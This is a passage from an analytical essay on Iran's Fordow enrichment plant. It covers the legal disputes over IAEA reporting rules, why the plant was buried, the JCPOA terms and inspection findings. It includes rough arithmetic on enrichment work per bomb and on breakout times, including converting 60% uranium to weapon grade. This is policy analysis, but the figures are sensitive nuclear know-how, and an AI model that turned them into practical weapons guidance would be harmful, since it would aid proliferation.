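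Ford did not discuss Rautenbach's statement, though the two disagree. Ford inferred non-compliance under the Statute directly from a breach of the Subsidiary Arrangements, while Rautenbach suggested that such a breach might not even violate the safeguards agreement. Ford's reading has some support in the word "shall", but it would oblige the Board to report every missed deadline, however trivial, to the Security Council. Rautenbach's reading avoids that result but lets the Board delay for political reasons, which was Ford's complaint.

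ElBaradei, more careful in his wording than either side, said around the end of September 2009 that Iran was "on the wrong side of the law", but only "insofar as informing the agency about the construction".

### The order to stop enriching

The Security Council's demand raised a separate legal problem. On 23 December 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1737 under Article 41 of Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007). Such decisions bind every UN member. The Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, including research and development, and to let the IAEA verify the suspension.

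All the dates Iran has given for the start of work at Fordow fall after this order. Prompt notice would have met the requirements of Code 3.1, but it would also have revealed to the agency that Iran was disobeying the Council. Natanz was already in that position, since it was declared and inspected but still unlawful under the Council's order.

Iran denied that the Council had any lawful role. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2008), it argued that the IAEA can refer a country to the Council only under certain conditions, and it equated non-compliance with diversion to military use. Iran's ambassador to the agency was still making a version of this argument in September 2026, when he told the Board that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

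That standard is higher than the one in Iran's own agreement, where Article 19 requires the Board to find only that the agency cannot rule out diversion. The Council's powers under the Charter also do not depend on a prior IAEA finding. Iran's objection is therefore more persuasive as a complaint about politics than as a reason to treat the order as void.

### The Board's resolution and the loss of confidence

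The Board of Governors adopted a resolution on Fordow on 27 November 2009. The full text appears in UN Secretary-General Ban's *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General* (2009). The Board wrote that Iran had built the plant "in breach of" its obligation to suspend enrichment. It described the late notice in the agency's milder phrase, "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". It did not declare Iran in non-compliance over either matter, and it did not complain about the plant's depth.

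The Board urged Iran to stop construction at once, to apply the modified code, and to explain the plant's purpose and history. Ford had predicted a week earlier that nobody would report the violations to the Security Council. The Board did ask the Director General to send its resolution to the Council, but it did not make the finding of non-compliance that Ford thought the Statute required.

The Board also took up the IAEA's remark to Iran that the declaration of Fordow reduced confidence that no other nuclear facilities were under construction. If a state follows the modified code, inspectors can take its silence to mean that it has not decided to build anything new. Fordow showed that Iran might say nothing for two years while it built an enrichment plant, so its silence about other sites was no longer reassuring.

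Iran's assurances left room for doubt. It told the agency that it had no other undeclared facilities under construction or in operation, and that it would report future ones "according to Iran's obligations to the Agency". The first assurance did not cover plants that Iran had decided to build but not yet begun. The second added little because Iran still followed the 180-day rule. On 6 November the agency therefore asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other facility, and the Board repeated the request in its resolution. Ford was also concerned that Iran had described Fordow as one of a number of prepared "contingency centers" without saying how many there were.

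The agency also objected on practical grounds, because late notice leaves it less time to plan how to inspect a new plant. Iran was by then the only state not applying the modified code among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

### The code since 2010

In June 2010 the Security Council gave the modified code a second legal basis. It "decided" in resolution 1929 that Iran must comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including by applying the modified code (IAEA, 2010). After that, Iran could no longer rely only on its reading of Article 39, because the Council can impose duties of its own. But the resolution came nine months after Iran declared Fordow, so it could not make the earlier delay unlawful.

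Iran returned to the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, known as the JCPOA, which took effect on 16 January 2016. It promised to apply the code for as long as its safeguards agreement remained in force. The Council's earlier resolutions lapsed under the same settlement. The parties did not decide who had been right in 2007, but the disagreement mattered less while Iran applied the code.

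The dispute over the modified code resumed after the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to reduce cooperation with the IAEA, and Iran stopped applying the code on 23 February 2021. The day before, the AEOI announced in IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA* (2021) that only Iran's safeguards commitments would continue. The IAEA could accept that wording because, unlike Iran, it counted the modified code among those commitments.

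By then Iran had changed its argument to say that the code was a voluntary measure under the JCPOA, which it could drop because the other parties had broken their side of the deal. IRNA (2024) published a version of this argument, and Iran (2025) repeated it to the IAEA in June 2025, adding that the code "does not constitute a safeguards obligation". Iran relied on paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, which let it stop meeting its commitments if others failed to meet theirs.

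Those paragraphs can release Iran only from duties that the JCPOA created. Iran had accepted the code in 2003, twelve years before the deal, as its ambassador acknowledged in September 2009. So even if Iran left the JCPOA completely, the two sides would return to their 2007 dispute, in which the agency had the stronger case.

The IAEA has since used stronger language. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the Director General described Iran's failure to apply the code as "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement". In 2009 the agency had said only that the failure conflicted with the Subsidiary Arrangements, and Rautenbach had doubted that the agreement itself was at issue. The Director General did not explain the change. He still cited Article 39 and Iran's 2003 acceptance of the code, and recalled that the agency had reminded Iran of both in February 2024.

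The Security Council's demands are also in dispute again. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of the six earlier resolutions, and they took effect again on 28 September 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. If the resolutions are valid, Iran must suspend enrichment and apply the modified code. Iran calls their return "null and void", and Najafi told the Board that two permanent members of the Council also reject it.

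Most of the Board has sided with the agency. On 10 June, the Board adopted the IAEA resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions, stressing Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1". In September, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) repeated that Iran cannot suspend the code unilaterally.

Iran now also argues that war has made normal safeguards impossible. Najafi cited two articles of the Vienna Convention, one on events that make a treaty impossible to perform and one on fundamental changes of circumstances. Even if they apply to access to bombed plants, they cannot explain why Iran stopped applying the code in February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes.

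The argument over whether the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council has also resurfaced. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at other locations. In September 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the Board report that finding to the Security Council. They called this step "mandatory", as Ford would have, but acknowledged that the Board had put it off for more than a year. The delay better fits Rautenbach's view of the Board's discretion.

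The dispute over the code now extends to reactors. Iran has publicly announced several new ones, and in November 2023 the AEOI's head, Mohammad Eslami, spoke of starting to excavate one reactor's main building within days. The IAEA has received no early design information for any of them, which limits its ability to check their designs during construction.

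## Why was the plant buried, and why did other states object to its depth?

Governments and analysts began arguing about Fordow's depth in September 2009, but the Board did not complain about it that November. Iran said it had put the plant inside a mountain so that it could keep enriching uranium if someone bombed Natanz. The threat of attack explains the depth well but only partly explains why Iran took so long to declare the plant. The plant's size is weak evidence of its purpose, because a back-up plant and a small weapons plant could need the same number of centrifuges. Once inspectors were working at Fordow regularly, Israel and the six powers objected to the depth itself, because it would protect the plant if Iran ever started making weapon-grade uranium there.

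### Iran's case for a protected back-up

In its letter of 28 October 2009, quoted by the IAEA, Iran linked the plant to threats against Natanz. It said the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran had asked the Passive Defence Organization for a site for a "contingency enrichment plant", so that enrichment would not stop "in the case of any military attack".

Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the AEOI, told reporters in late September that Iran had chosen the foot of a mountain "on purpose", to protect the plant from air attack (China Daily, 2009). The site was also next to a Revolutionary Guards compound with its own air defences. Salehi said Iran would have needed to set up another air defence system at any other site (PBS, 2009).

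Iran could point to two earlier Israeli attacks. Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and hit a suspected nuclear facility in Syria in September 2007, according to a 2010 news report on the website Current Events and the Psychology of Politics. By Iran's account, the AEOI received the Fordow site in the same half-year as the Syrian raid. Porter, writing for Inter Press Service, linked the plant to American threats made earlier in 2007. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, later told TIME (2012) that Iraq and Syria had been "derailed from their aspirations by other means".

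The Iraqi reactor was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it, so Iran had reason to doubt that declaring a plant would protect it. *Does Israel Need to Strike Fordow*, from the American security think tank JINSA, suggests that Iran also learned from the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, which had relied on a few sites above ground. Iran instead spread its programme over several sites, and added Fordow after realising that the earth and concrete over Natanz were not enough protection.

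### Does the threat explain the depth?

Fordow's depth supports Iran's explanation. Natanz lies under about 22 metres of earth, while estimates for Fordow range from about 80 metres to nearly 100. In a dispute over Fordow's purpose, Albright and Brannan (2009), both critics of Iran, judged in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* that an air attack would probably destroy Natanz, but that Fordow could survive even if bombs closed its tunnel entrances.

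Iran may have wanted this protection well before 2007. Albright and colleagues noticed that the tunnel drawings from the Tehran archive, which Israeli officials date to before about 2004, include traps at the entrances to stop blast and debris from bombs. If the drawings are genuine, they support Iran's claim that it dug deep for protection but undermine its claim that the plant was civilian. A government expecting an air raid has good reason to bury either a civilian or a military plant, so depth alone is poor evidence of which it was building.

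Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 2010 that Iran would have reduced the risk of bombing more by being more open with the IAEA than by burying the plant. Their advice was reasonable, since other states threatened Natanz only because it could help Iran make a bomb. But Iran could answer that Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, and the United States later bombed Fordow after more than fifteen years of inspections.

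### Does it explain the silence?

The mountain would have protected the plant just as well if Iran had declared it in 2007. Publicity would even have helped with one of the plant's suggested purposes, deterrence, because a plant can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. Barzashka and Oelrich reported that some Iranian sources described protected plants as a deterrent, since bombing Natanz would achieve less if Iran could keep enriching elsewhere.

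The best argument for Iran's secrecy is that it protected the site during construction, when a site is most vulnerable. Israel struck the Iraqi reactor before it was finished. A report to the IAEA would have alerted the governments on its Board, including the United States, while Iran was still equipping the tunnels and preparing their defences.

Iran did not rely on this argument in 2009. The political source whose statement Iran Watch published on 2 October defended the silence on legal grounds, claiming that Iran was "entitled not to make the news in this respect public". According to the American talking points in *Official Comments Qom Disclosure*, only the most senior AEOI officials knew about the site. Such secrecy would make sense whether Iran feared bombing or was planning a covert weapons plant.

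Secrecy can protect a site. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, the Passive Defence Organization has both camouflaged facilities and hardened them (built or buried them to survive attack) since the early 2010s. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch considered whether Iran might now prefer small secret plants. It calculated that 1,000 centrifuges would fit in about the space of two and a half basketball courts, and so might be easier to hide.

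However, a state that hides a plant from bombers by not declaring it to the IAEA also hides it from inspectors. At the White House briefing in September 2009, an American official explained why a secret plant would appeal to a government that wanted a bomb. Inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran made weapon-grade uranium there, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume it was building a bomb. An undeclared plant would avoid both problems because it would have no inspectors.

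A state secretly working on a bomb is especially likely to face threats and could use them as an excuse for secrecy, which is a good reason not to let states keep quiet just because they feel threatened. Iran could have declared the plant and kept the sensitive design papers in Iran, but it would still have had to reveal the plant's existence and location, the information an attacker most needs. The threat gives Iran an understandable motive for silence, but it does not show that the silence was harmless.

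### What could 3,000 centrifuges produce?

Crail reported that when the Western leaders revealed Fordow, they called it "inconsistent with a peaceful [nuclear] program". Their argument depended heavily on the plant's size. The official at the White House briefing said that 3,000 centrifuges made no commercial sense but were "the right size" for "a bomb or two a year". *What Else Is Iran Hiding?* (Gerami and Acton, 2009) also judged the plant clearly better suited to military use than Natanz.

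Recent figures from the physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, make it possible to check this. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 20,000 kg of 5% enriched uranium a year. Each kilogram takes about 7.3 SWU, so a year's fuel takes 146,000 SWU. (The earlier figure of 100,000 SWU was for 3.5% fuel.)

Holdren assumes that weapons use uranium enriched to 93%, which takes 202 SWU per kilogram to produce from natural uranium. He estimates that an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress the uranium, contains about 25 kg, so one bomb takes 25 × 202 = 5,050 SWU. If Iran started with uranium already enriched to 5%, it would need only 58 more SWU per kilogram, or 1,450 SWU for the bomb.

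Iran planned to fill Fordow with IR-1s, its oldest centrifuge model. Holdren puts the output of each at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, so 3,000 would produce 2,400 to 3,000. Estimates from 2009 varied more widely. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, defended a figure of 0.44 SWU, while Albright and Brannan thought even 0.6 to 0.7 was too low. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) estimated that the machines were achieving about 0.5 SWU but could in theory reach 2.

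The table applies Holdren's reactor and bomb requirements to four of these outputs.

| SWU per centrifuge per year | Source of the output figure | Plant's SWU per year | Time to make one year's reactor fuel | Time per bomb from natural uranium | Time per bomb from 5% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Barzashka and Oelrich | 1,320 | 111 years | 3.8 years | 13 months |
| 0.6 | Albright and Brannan, low estimate | 1,800 | 81 years | 2.8 years | 10 months |
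| 1.0 | Holdren, upper figure | 3,000 | 49 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 2.0 | Iran Watch, estimated capacity | 6,000 | 24 years | 10 months | 3 months |

Even on the most generous estimate, Fordow would take decades to make one year's fuel for one reactor. The claim that it could make "a bomb or two a year" depends more on the assumptions. Given these requirements for a bomb, the plant could make one a year from natural uranium only if its centrifuges performed much better than Iran's had by 2009. It could reach that rate more easily from low-enriched uranium produced at Natanz.

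Analysts also disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs. Iran Watch assumed 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* used 27.8 kg for the simplest bomb. Albright and Brannan assumed that Iran would leave 0.5% U-235 in the waste rather than the 0.3% in Holdren's example, which saves enrichment work but uses roughly twice as much natural uranium. With that assumption, they calculated that even poorly performing centrifuges could make 12 to 14 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, almost enough for one crude weapon.

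The dispute over the centrifuges' output was about how to read the IAEA's data from Natanz. Albright and Brannan believed that many machines counted as running were actually broken or idle, so the working ones must be producing more than the average suggested. They noted that daily production stayed level between June and October 2009 while the number of machines in use fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that this argument relied on the operator's own logbooks. The agency's independently calibrated measurements showed output per machine rising only from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU.

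Barzashka and Oelrich had the better measurements for 2009. Holdren's later figures suggest that the centrifuges eventually performed about twice as well, which is closer to what Albright and Brannan expected. This does not refute the lower estimate, because Barzashka and Oelrich meant it only for Fordow's near future.

### A back-up plant or a weapons plant?

Barzashka and Oelrich concluded that Fordow alone was too small to fuel a reactor and, at more than three years per bomb, too slow for a secret weapons programme. Using low-enriched uranium from Natanz would be faster, but inspectors would almost certainly notice the missing material long before Iran had enough for a bomb. If Iran expected discovery, it would do better to expel the inspectors and enrich as fast as possible at the much larger Natanz plant.

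Albright and Brannan thought this underrated the value of protection. They argued that Iran would plan on being discovered and would want a plant that could survive the air strikes that followed. Natanz could work faster, but air strikes could destroy it.

Iran's explanation that Fordow was a back-up for Natanz partly answers the argument about its size. A back-up would not have to fuel a power reactor, which Natanz could not do at the time either. In early November 2009, Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges could have replaced about three-quarters of those, but only 6% of the roughly 50,000 that Iran eventually planned for Natanz.

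Commercial logic was also a poor test of Iran's intentions. Barzashka and Oelrich observed that a government bureaucracy, rather than a company, made the decisions, and that buying enrichment abroad would already have been cheaper. Iran was paying extra for independence, and could regard a protected plant as further insurance. Even if Iran meant Fordow only to deter an attack on Natanz, the plant would need to preserve the ability to make material for a bomb, because that was the capability attackers feared. Iran might therefore have built a plant of the same size whether its aims were purely civilian or it wanted weapons.

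The back-up account has other weaknesses. Iran told the IAEA that Fordow would depend on Natanz for assembling centrifuges and decontaminating equipment, so an attack that disabled Natanz would also have cut off some of Fordow's support. JINSA adds that the other stages of uranium production had no comparable protection. Fordow could have run on stored uranium for a while, but Iran would have struggled to keep it supplied if bombs had destroyed the conversion plant at Isfahan.

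Iran's description of Fordow as a "pilot" plant was also odd. As Crail noted, Iran already had a pilot plant at Natanz, where it tested new models singly and in groups of ten, and it did not seem to be preparing Fordow for such small groups. Iran did tell the IAEA that it might later install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow, and Salehi said in October 2009 that he hoped to do so. Those centrifuges would have made Fordow a better back-up, but also a faster source of weapon-grade uranium.

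### Ten more protected sites

On 29 November 2009, two days after the Board had asked about undisclosed plans, Iran said it would build ten new enrichment sites besides Fordow. Salehi called the decision "a firm reply to the indecent move" by the six powers, according to The Washington Times (2009).

Many in the West regarded the plan as a bluff. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* (2010), Barzashka recalled press reports that Iran might need decades to carry it out, and that an official at the Institute for Science and International Security had compared taking it seriously to "believing in the tooth fairy". She thought it was a mistake to dismiss the plan. A week before the announcement, she and Oelrich had argued that Fordow made sense only with better centrifuges or as one of several similar plants.

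She also accused Western officials and commentators of inconsistency for treating Iran's plan for more sites as both an empty boast and a grave new danger. By spring 2010, as Washington sought new sanctions, intelligence agencies were said to suspect that Iran was preparing more sites, although Iran had announced them months earlier.

Ten plants like Fordow could not have fueled one large power reactor. At 0.44 SWU per machine, their 30,000 centrifuges would produce 13,200 SWU a year, about 9% of what such a reactor needs, but enough to make two or three bombs a year from natural uranium. At 1 SWU per machine, they could supply a fifth of the reactor's annual fuel or material for about six bombs a year. Barzashka and Oelrich concluded that such a network would suit a modest weapons programme, but thought it might also be insurance for a civilian one.

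In Barzashka's view, the announcement changed the danger the plants posed. Because Iran had made its plans public, it would eventually have to place the sites under safeguards, so it could not easily use them to make weapon-grade uranium in secret. The greater risk was that Iran would expel the inspectors during a crisis and enrich openly at several protected plants, which would be harder for Israel to bomb than one.

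Her colleague Oelrich was more suspicious. He wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* that it was "getting harder and harder to give Iran the benefit of the doubt". He thought Fordow might have been one of several planned secret plants, and the only one other states had found. If so, the public announcement let Iran continue the same project legally, at least under its own reading of the reporting rules.

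In February 2010 Salehi said Iran hoped to start work on two of the sites in the Iranian year beginning that March. But Iran did not declare another enrichment plant until June 2025, at Isfahan, so the sceptics were right to doubt the scale of the plan.

### The "zone of immunity"

By 2012 Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow under regular inspection. The strongest objection to the plant was now that other states might be unable to stop Iran from using it for weapons, even if they knew exactly what was happening inside.

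Barak was the best-known advocate of this argument. According to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, he warned in November 2011 that in about nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's programme. He said Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its programme over more sites "with many more hidden elements". His early version of the argument therefore included concealment, but his main concern was whether an attack could succeed, which applied equally to a site everyone knew about.

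Barak suggested, in a statement quoted in emptywheel's *Iran Moves Toward Opening Parchin to IAEA* (2012), that the dividing line might come before Iran decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a weapon. It might come when "dispersal, protection and survivability efforts" made a strike impractical. Iran could therefore cross Barak's line without breaking a reporting rule or deciding to build a bomb.

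Fordow was central to Israel's fear that Iran would move too much of its nuclear programme out of reach. In February 2012, Katz reported in *Barak: Iran's nuclear program nearing 'immunity zone'* that Barak had previously said no conventional strike could destroy the plant. Barak told TIME that Israel had less time to decide than the United States because its military capabilities were smaller. Iran had buried the plant to discourage an attack, but its depth also gave Israel a reason to attack sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) reported that Barak had described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when Israeli plans to strike fell through.

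Depth matters even at an inspected plant because inspectors can only raise the alarm. If Iran attempted a "breakout", a rapid effort to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, other states would need to stop it in time:

time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Frequent inspections help inspectors detect a breakout sooner, while more centrifuges and larger stocks of enriched uranium make the breakout itself faster. Depth makes a military response slower or more likely to fail, which makes early warning less useful.

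Shashank Joshi found Barak's argument vague in *What is the zone of immunity?*, written in 2012 for RUSI, a British defence think tank. If "immunity" meant that an attack could not end the programme permanently, Iran already had it, since American commanders expected an Israeli strike only to delay the programme. If it meant that an attack could not delay the programme long enough, Israel had to say how long was enough. There was also almost no evidence that Iran was still strengthening Fordow's defences. The site's depth was roughly constant, so it could not explain why time was running out.

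Joshi therefore looked at how fast Iran could break out. By August 2012 it had 2,140 centrifuges installed at Fordow, twice as many as in May, though it was not using the new ones. It had produced 189.4 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, but had converted or was converting more than half for reactor fuel, leaving too little for even one bomb. Inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice, and Iran would need about another year to build a usable device. On these figures, other states had ample time to detect a breakout and respond. Joshi concluded that the zone of immunity was mainly rhetoric, meant partly to persuade Israel's allies to tighten sanctions.

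Opinions also differed on how well the mountain protected the plant. Joshi wrote that even the largest American bunker-busting bomb might not damage targets at that depth. Iran's civil defence chief had called Fordow "impregnable", but emptywheel cited a February 2012 newspaper report in which American military planners disagreed. If they were right, Fordow might have been safe from Israel but not from the United States.

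Another objection was that Barak's argument made war easier to justify. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that an attack on these grounds would target a "latent capability" rather than an actual weapons programme. It would also penalise Iran for protecting a plant that it had declared and opened to inspectors. Israel's best reply was that inspections restrain a state only if it expects consequences for cheating, and that a plant nobody can destroy weakens this expectation. The underlying disagreement is about whether other states are entitled to keep the option of using force, and the safeguards agreement does not settle that question.

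Joshi's reassurance also depended on Iran's stock of enriched uranium being small. The stock later grew, and before the 2025 strikes it included an estimated 440 kg enriched to 60%. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium from 60% to 93% takes only 5.3 SWU per kilogram of product, or about 130 SWU for the 25 kg in a bomb. A plant producing 3,000 SWU a year, which had seemed too small for weapons, could do that work in about 16 days.

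Fordow's depth was worrying because it could help the plant survive an attack. During Israel's campaign in June 2025, Nephew, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, warned that Fordow could in theory keep operating after Israel had destroyed Iran's other plants, and that its product could then supply a secret weapons programme. In 2009, Iran had described this ability to keep operating as the whole purpose of its "contingency" plant.

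### The demand to close Fordow and the 2015 terms

At talks in Baghdad in May 2012, the six powers proposed that Iran stop enriching uranium to 20%, send its stock of that material abroad and close Fordow. In return they offered, among other things, fuel for Iran's research reactor and spare parts for its civilian aircraft. Diplomats summarised the proposal as "stop, shut and ship". Iran refused, arguing that it still needed a protected back-up while other states were threatening it.

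By then Iran had declared Fordow and inspectors were visiting it. The powers wanted enrichment there to end, so more information about the plant would not have met their demand. An operating plant at Fordow could turn uranium enriched to 20% into weapon-grade material relatively quickly, in a place where bombs might not reach it.

Under the JCPOA, a 2015 compromise, Iran kept the site but agreed not to enrich uranium, conduct enrichment research or hold nuclear material there for fifteen years. It could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in one wing, arranged in six cascades. Two cascades would produce stable isotopes for medicine, industry and research, and four would stand idle. Iran would remove the other centrifuges and turn the site into a nuclear physics and technology centre.

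These terms reduced the risk of a fast breakout at a protected site. At Holdren's figure of 0.8 to 1 SWU per machine a year, 1,044 centrifuges would need about five or six years to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. Iran would first have to bring in uranium and convert the isotope cascades back to uranium enrichment, which inspectors would probably notice.

But the tunnels and some of the machines remained. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker criticized the negotiators for failing to close a deeply buried plant with "no credible civilian nuclear justification", where Iran could restart enrichment fairly quickly. Iran restarted enrichment there in November 2019, after the United States had left the deal.

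The deal was more lenient towards Natanz than Fordow. Iran could continue enriching uranium at Natanz, up to 3.67%, with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, nearly five times as many as the deal allowed at Fordow. Iran had begun building both plants without telling the IAEA, and both were under inspection by 2015, so late declaration alone cannot explain the difference. Fordow's military setting and disputed origins probably made the negotiators more cautious. But the size of the difference suggests that they also cared a great deal about whether a plant could be destroyed if the agreement collapsed.

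## What did inspectors do and find at Fordow once it was declared?

Inspectors had been visiting Fordow for more than five years when Iran and the six powers agreed the JCPOA, and they continued until 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Between their first and last visits, Fordow went from empty halls to producing most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors followed nearly every step. Their difficulties came from Iran's decisions about what to tell and show them, rather than from the site being underground.

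### Inspecting a plant inside a mountain

Fordow at first had no uranium for inspectors to measure. The IAEA reported that by mid-February 2010 inspectors had carried out five design information verifications (DIVs) there and taken swabs during three of them.

Once Iran brought uranium into Fordow, the IAEA could use the methods it already used at Natanz. The IAEA reported that by August 2012 its seals and cameras covered the nuclear material, the installed cascades, and the stations where operators feed in and draw off the uranium gas. The gas enters and leaves in cylinders, which inspectors can weigh. At Natanz they also took readings from the operator's scales, which the agency had calibrated independently.

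Inspectors weigh a cylinder to find how much gas it holds, and they send a small sample to a laboratory to measure the average enrichment of everything in the cylinder. Swabs pick up single particles, so they can reveal a high level of enrichment that the gas reached only briefly. They do not show how much gas reached that level, and they are poor evidence of when it did.

Inspectors checked the inventory every month and carried out a full physical inventory verification once a year. They also made unannounced inspections, for which they could give as little as two hours' notice. The IAEA (2025) sets "timeliness goals" for how often and how intensively it must check a plant to give assurance that nobody has diverted material or misused the equipment.

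None of these methods depends on how much rock lies above the hall. In its reports of February 2010, August 2012, February and May 2023, and May 2025, the agency listed many obstacles to its work in Iran, including missing design documents, late notice of changes and the loss of monitoring equipment, but it did not list Fordow's depth. The mountain does hide the halls from satellites, so access matters more there than at a plant where some activity is visible from above.

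### From 5% to 20%

Iran first declared Fordow as a plant for enriching uranium to at most 5%. By February 2012 it had changed the plant's declared purpose three times (Crail and Kimball, 2012, *February 2012 IAEA Report on Iran*). The table lists the main declarations up to the war.

| Iran's declaration | Declared use of the plant | What inspectors then found |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Enrichment up to 5% | No centrifuges by mid-February 2010 |
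| 2010 | Up to 5%, plus research and development | No enrichment yet |
| 2011 | Up to 20%, plus research and development | Enrichment to 20% from December 2011 |
| January 2012 | Up to 20% and up to 5% | Four cascades making 20% uranium in August 2012 |
| Early 2021 | Up to 20% and up to 5%, with newer IR-6 centrifuges added | Production at both levels |
| November 2022 | Up to 60% as well, starting from 5% uranium | Production under way two days later |
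| December 2024 | Up to 60%, starting from 20% uranium | A roughly sevenfold rise in output |
| June 2025 | More 20% uranium, and IR-6s in place of the old IR-1s | No visit before the war |

Fordow began by making 20% uranium, although Iran had first declared it as a 5% plant. On 14 December 2011 Iran started feeding gas into two connected cascades. Iran estimated that by 12 August 2012 it had fed in 482 kg of gas enriched to up to 5% and produced 65.3 kg enriched to up to 20%. These weights are for uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium. By then Fordow had made about a third of Iran's 20% material. Inspectors had verified the 50 kg of this product that Iran had withdrawn from the process.

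Iran said it needed 20% uranium for research reactor fuel. The IAEA still wanted Iran to explain the difference between the plant's original purpose and its new one. The safeguards agreement sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a state may change its plans if it gives proper notice, though Iran was still defying the Security Council's order to stop enriching. The change doesn't clearly show what Iran had intended in 2009. Iran had been making 20% uranium at the Natanz pilot plant since February 2010, and it may only have wanted to protect its most exposed work by moving it to its safest building. But a plant that makes 20% uranium is much closer to making material for a bomb.

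Swabs from this first period contained particles enriched above 20%. In April 2012 Iran disconnected the cylinder that was collecting the product, and the agency measured the enrichment of its contents at 19.2%. Inspectors had seen similar particles at the main Natanz plant, where the agency attributed them to a known effect of starting up cascades. The agency found Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with its own assessment and discussed with Iran how to prevent a recurrence.

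Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% in January 2014 under an interim deal, and the JCPOA then barred all enrichment at Fordow. Iran resumed enrichment in one wing of the plant in November 2019 and began enriching to 20% again on 4 January 2021. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran soon declared two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, whose 5% product would go straight into the cascades enriching to 20%. Between February 2021 and May 2025, inspectors verified 1,155.4 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20% from Fordow.

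### The start of 60% enrichment and an undeclared change

On 20 November 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would connect the two IR-6 cascades at Fordow, each with 166 machines, and use them to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. It also planned 14 more IR-6 cascades. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) dates the start of production to 21 November, and inspectors confirmed it on 22 November. Until then Iran had made its 60% uranium at the Natanz pilot plant, starting in April 2021.

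Article 45 of the safeguards agreement requires Iran to report relevant design changes early enough for the agency to adjust its checks. Iran had given too little notice before. In February 2010 the agency asked Iran not to start enriching uranium to 20% at the Natanz pilot plant until extra safeguards were in place. Inspectors arrived the next day and learned that Iran had begun feeding the cascade the previous evening. In November 2022 the agency responded to the new work at Fordow by inspecting the plant more often and more intensively.

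The extra inspections soon revealed an undeclared change to the connection between the two IR-6 cascades. By Iran's account, operators made the change on 16 January 2023, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. Inspectors found it on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. The cascades were still enriching uranium from 5% to 60%, but the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) described the new arrangement as "substantially different" from the one Iran had declared.

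According to footnotes in the agency's February report, the declared arrangement put the final step to 60% in a cascade with ordinary pipework. Iran had moved that step to the other cascade, which had modified pipes that made it easier to rearrange. This makes it easier to vary the product, but it also shortens the time needed to switch to a higher enrichment level.

On 23 January the agency told Iran that making the change without notice was inconsistent with Article 45. This finding was more serious than the one on Fordow's late declaration in 2009, because it concerned the safeguards agreement itself and not only the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran supplied new design information on 25 January, and inspectors checked it that day. Iran provided a further update a month later and also agreed to another increase in inspections.

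Iran made the change within hours of an inspection, and the agency had to discover it on its own. The timing suggests that Iran may have hoped to run the new arrangement for a while before anyone saw it. But inspectors could return at any time, and when they did, Iran told them the date of the change. Careless paperwork could also explain the failure to report it.

### The 83.7% particles

On 22 January, the day after they found the new connection, inspectors took swabs at the point where operators sample the plant's product. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapon grade. The agency told Iran that this did not match the declared enrichment level and asked where the particles had come from.

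Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred". It suggested they might have happened when it began 60% production in November 2022 or when it replaced a cylinder feeding the cascades. Reuters (2023) reported that such spikes can be accidental but that this one was relatively large.

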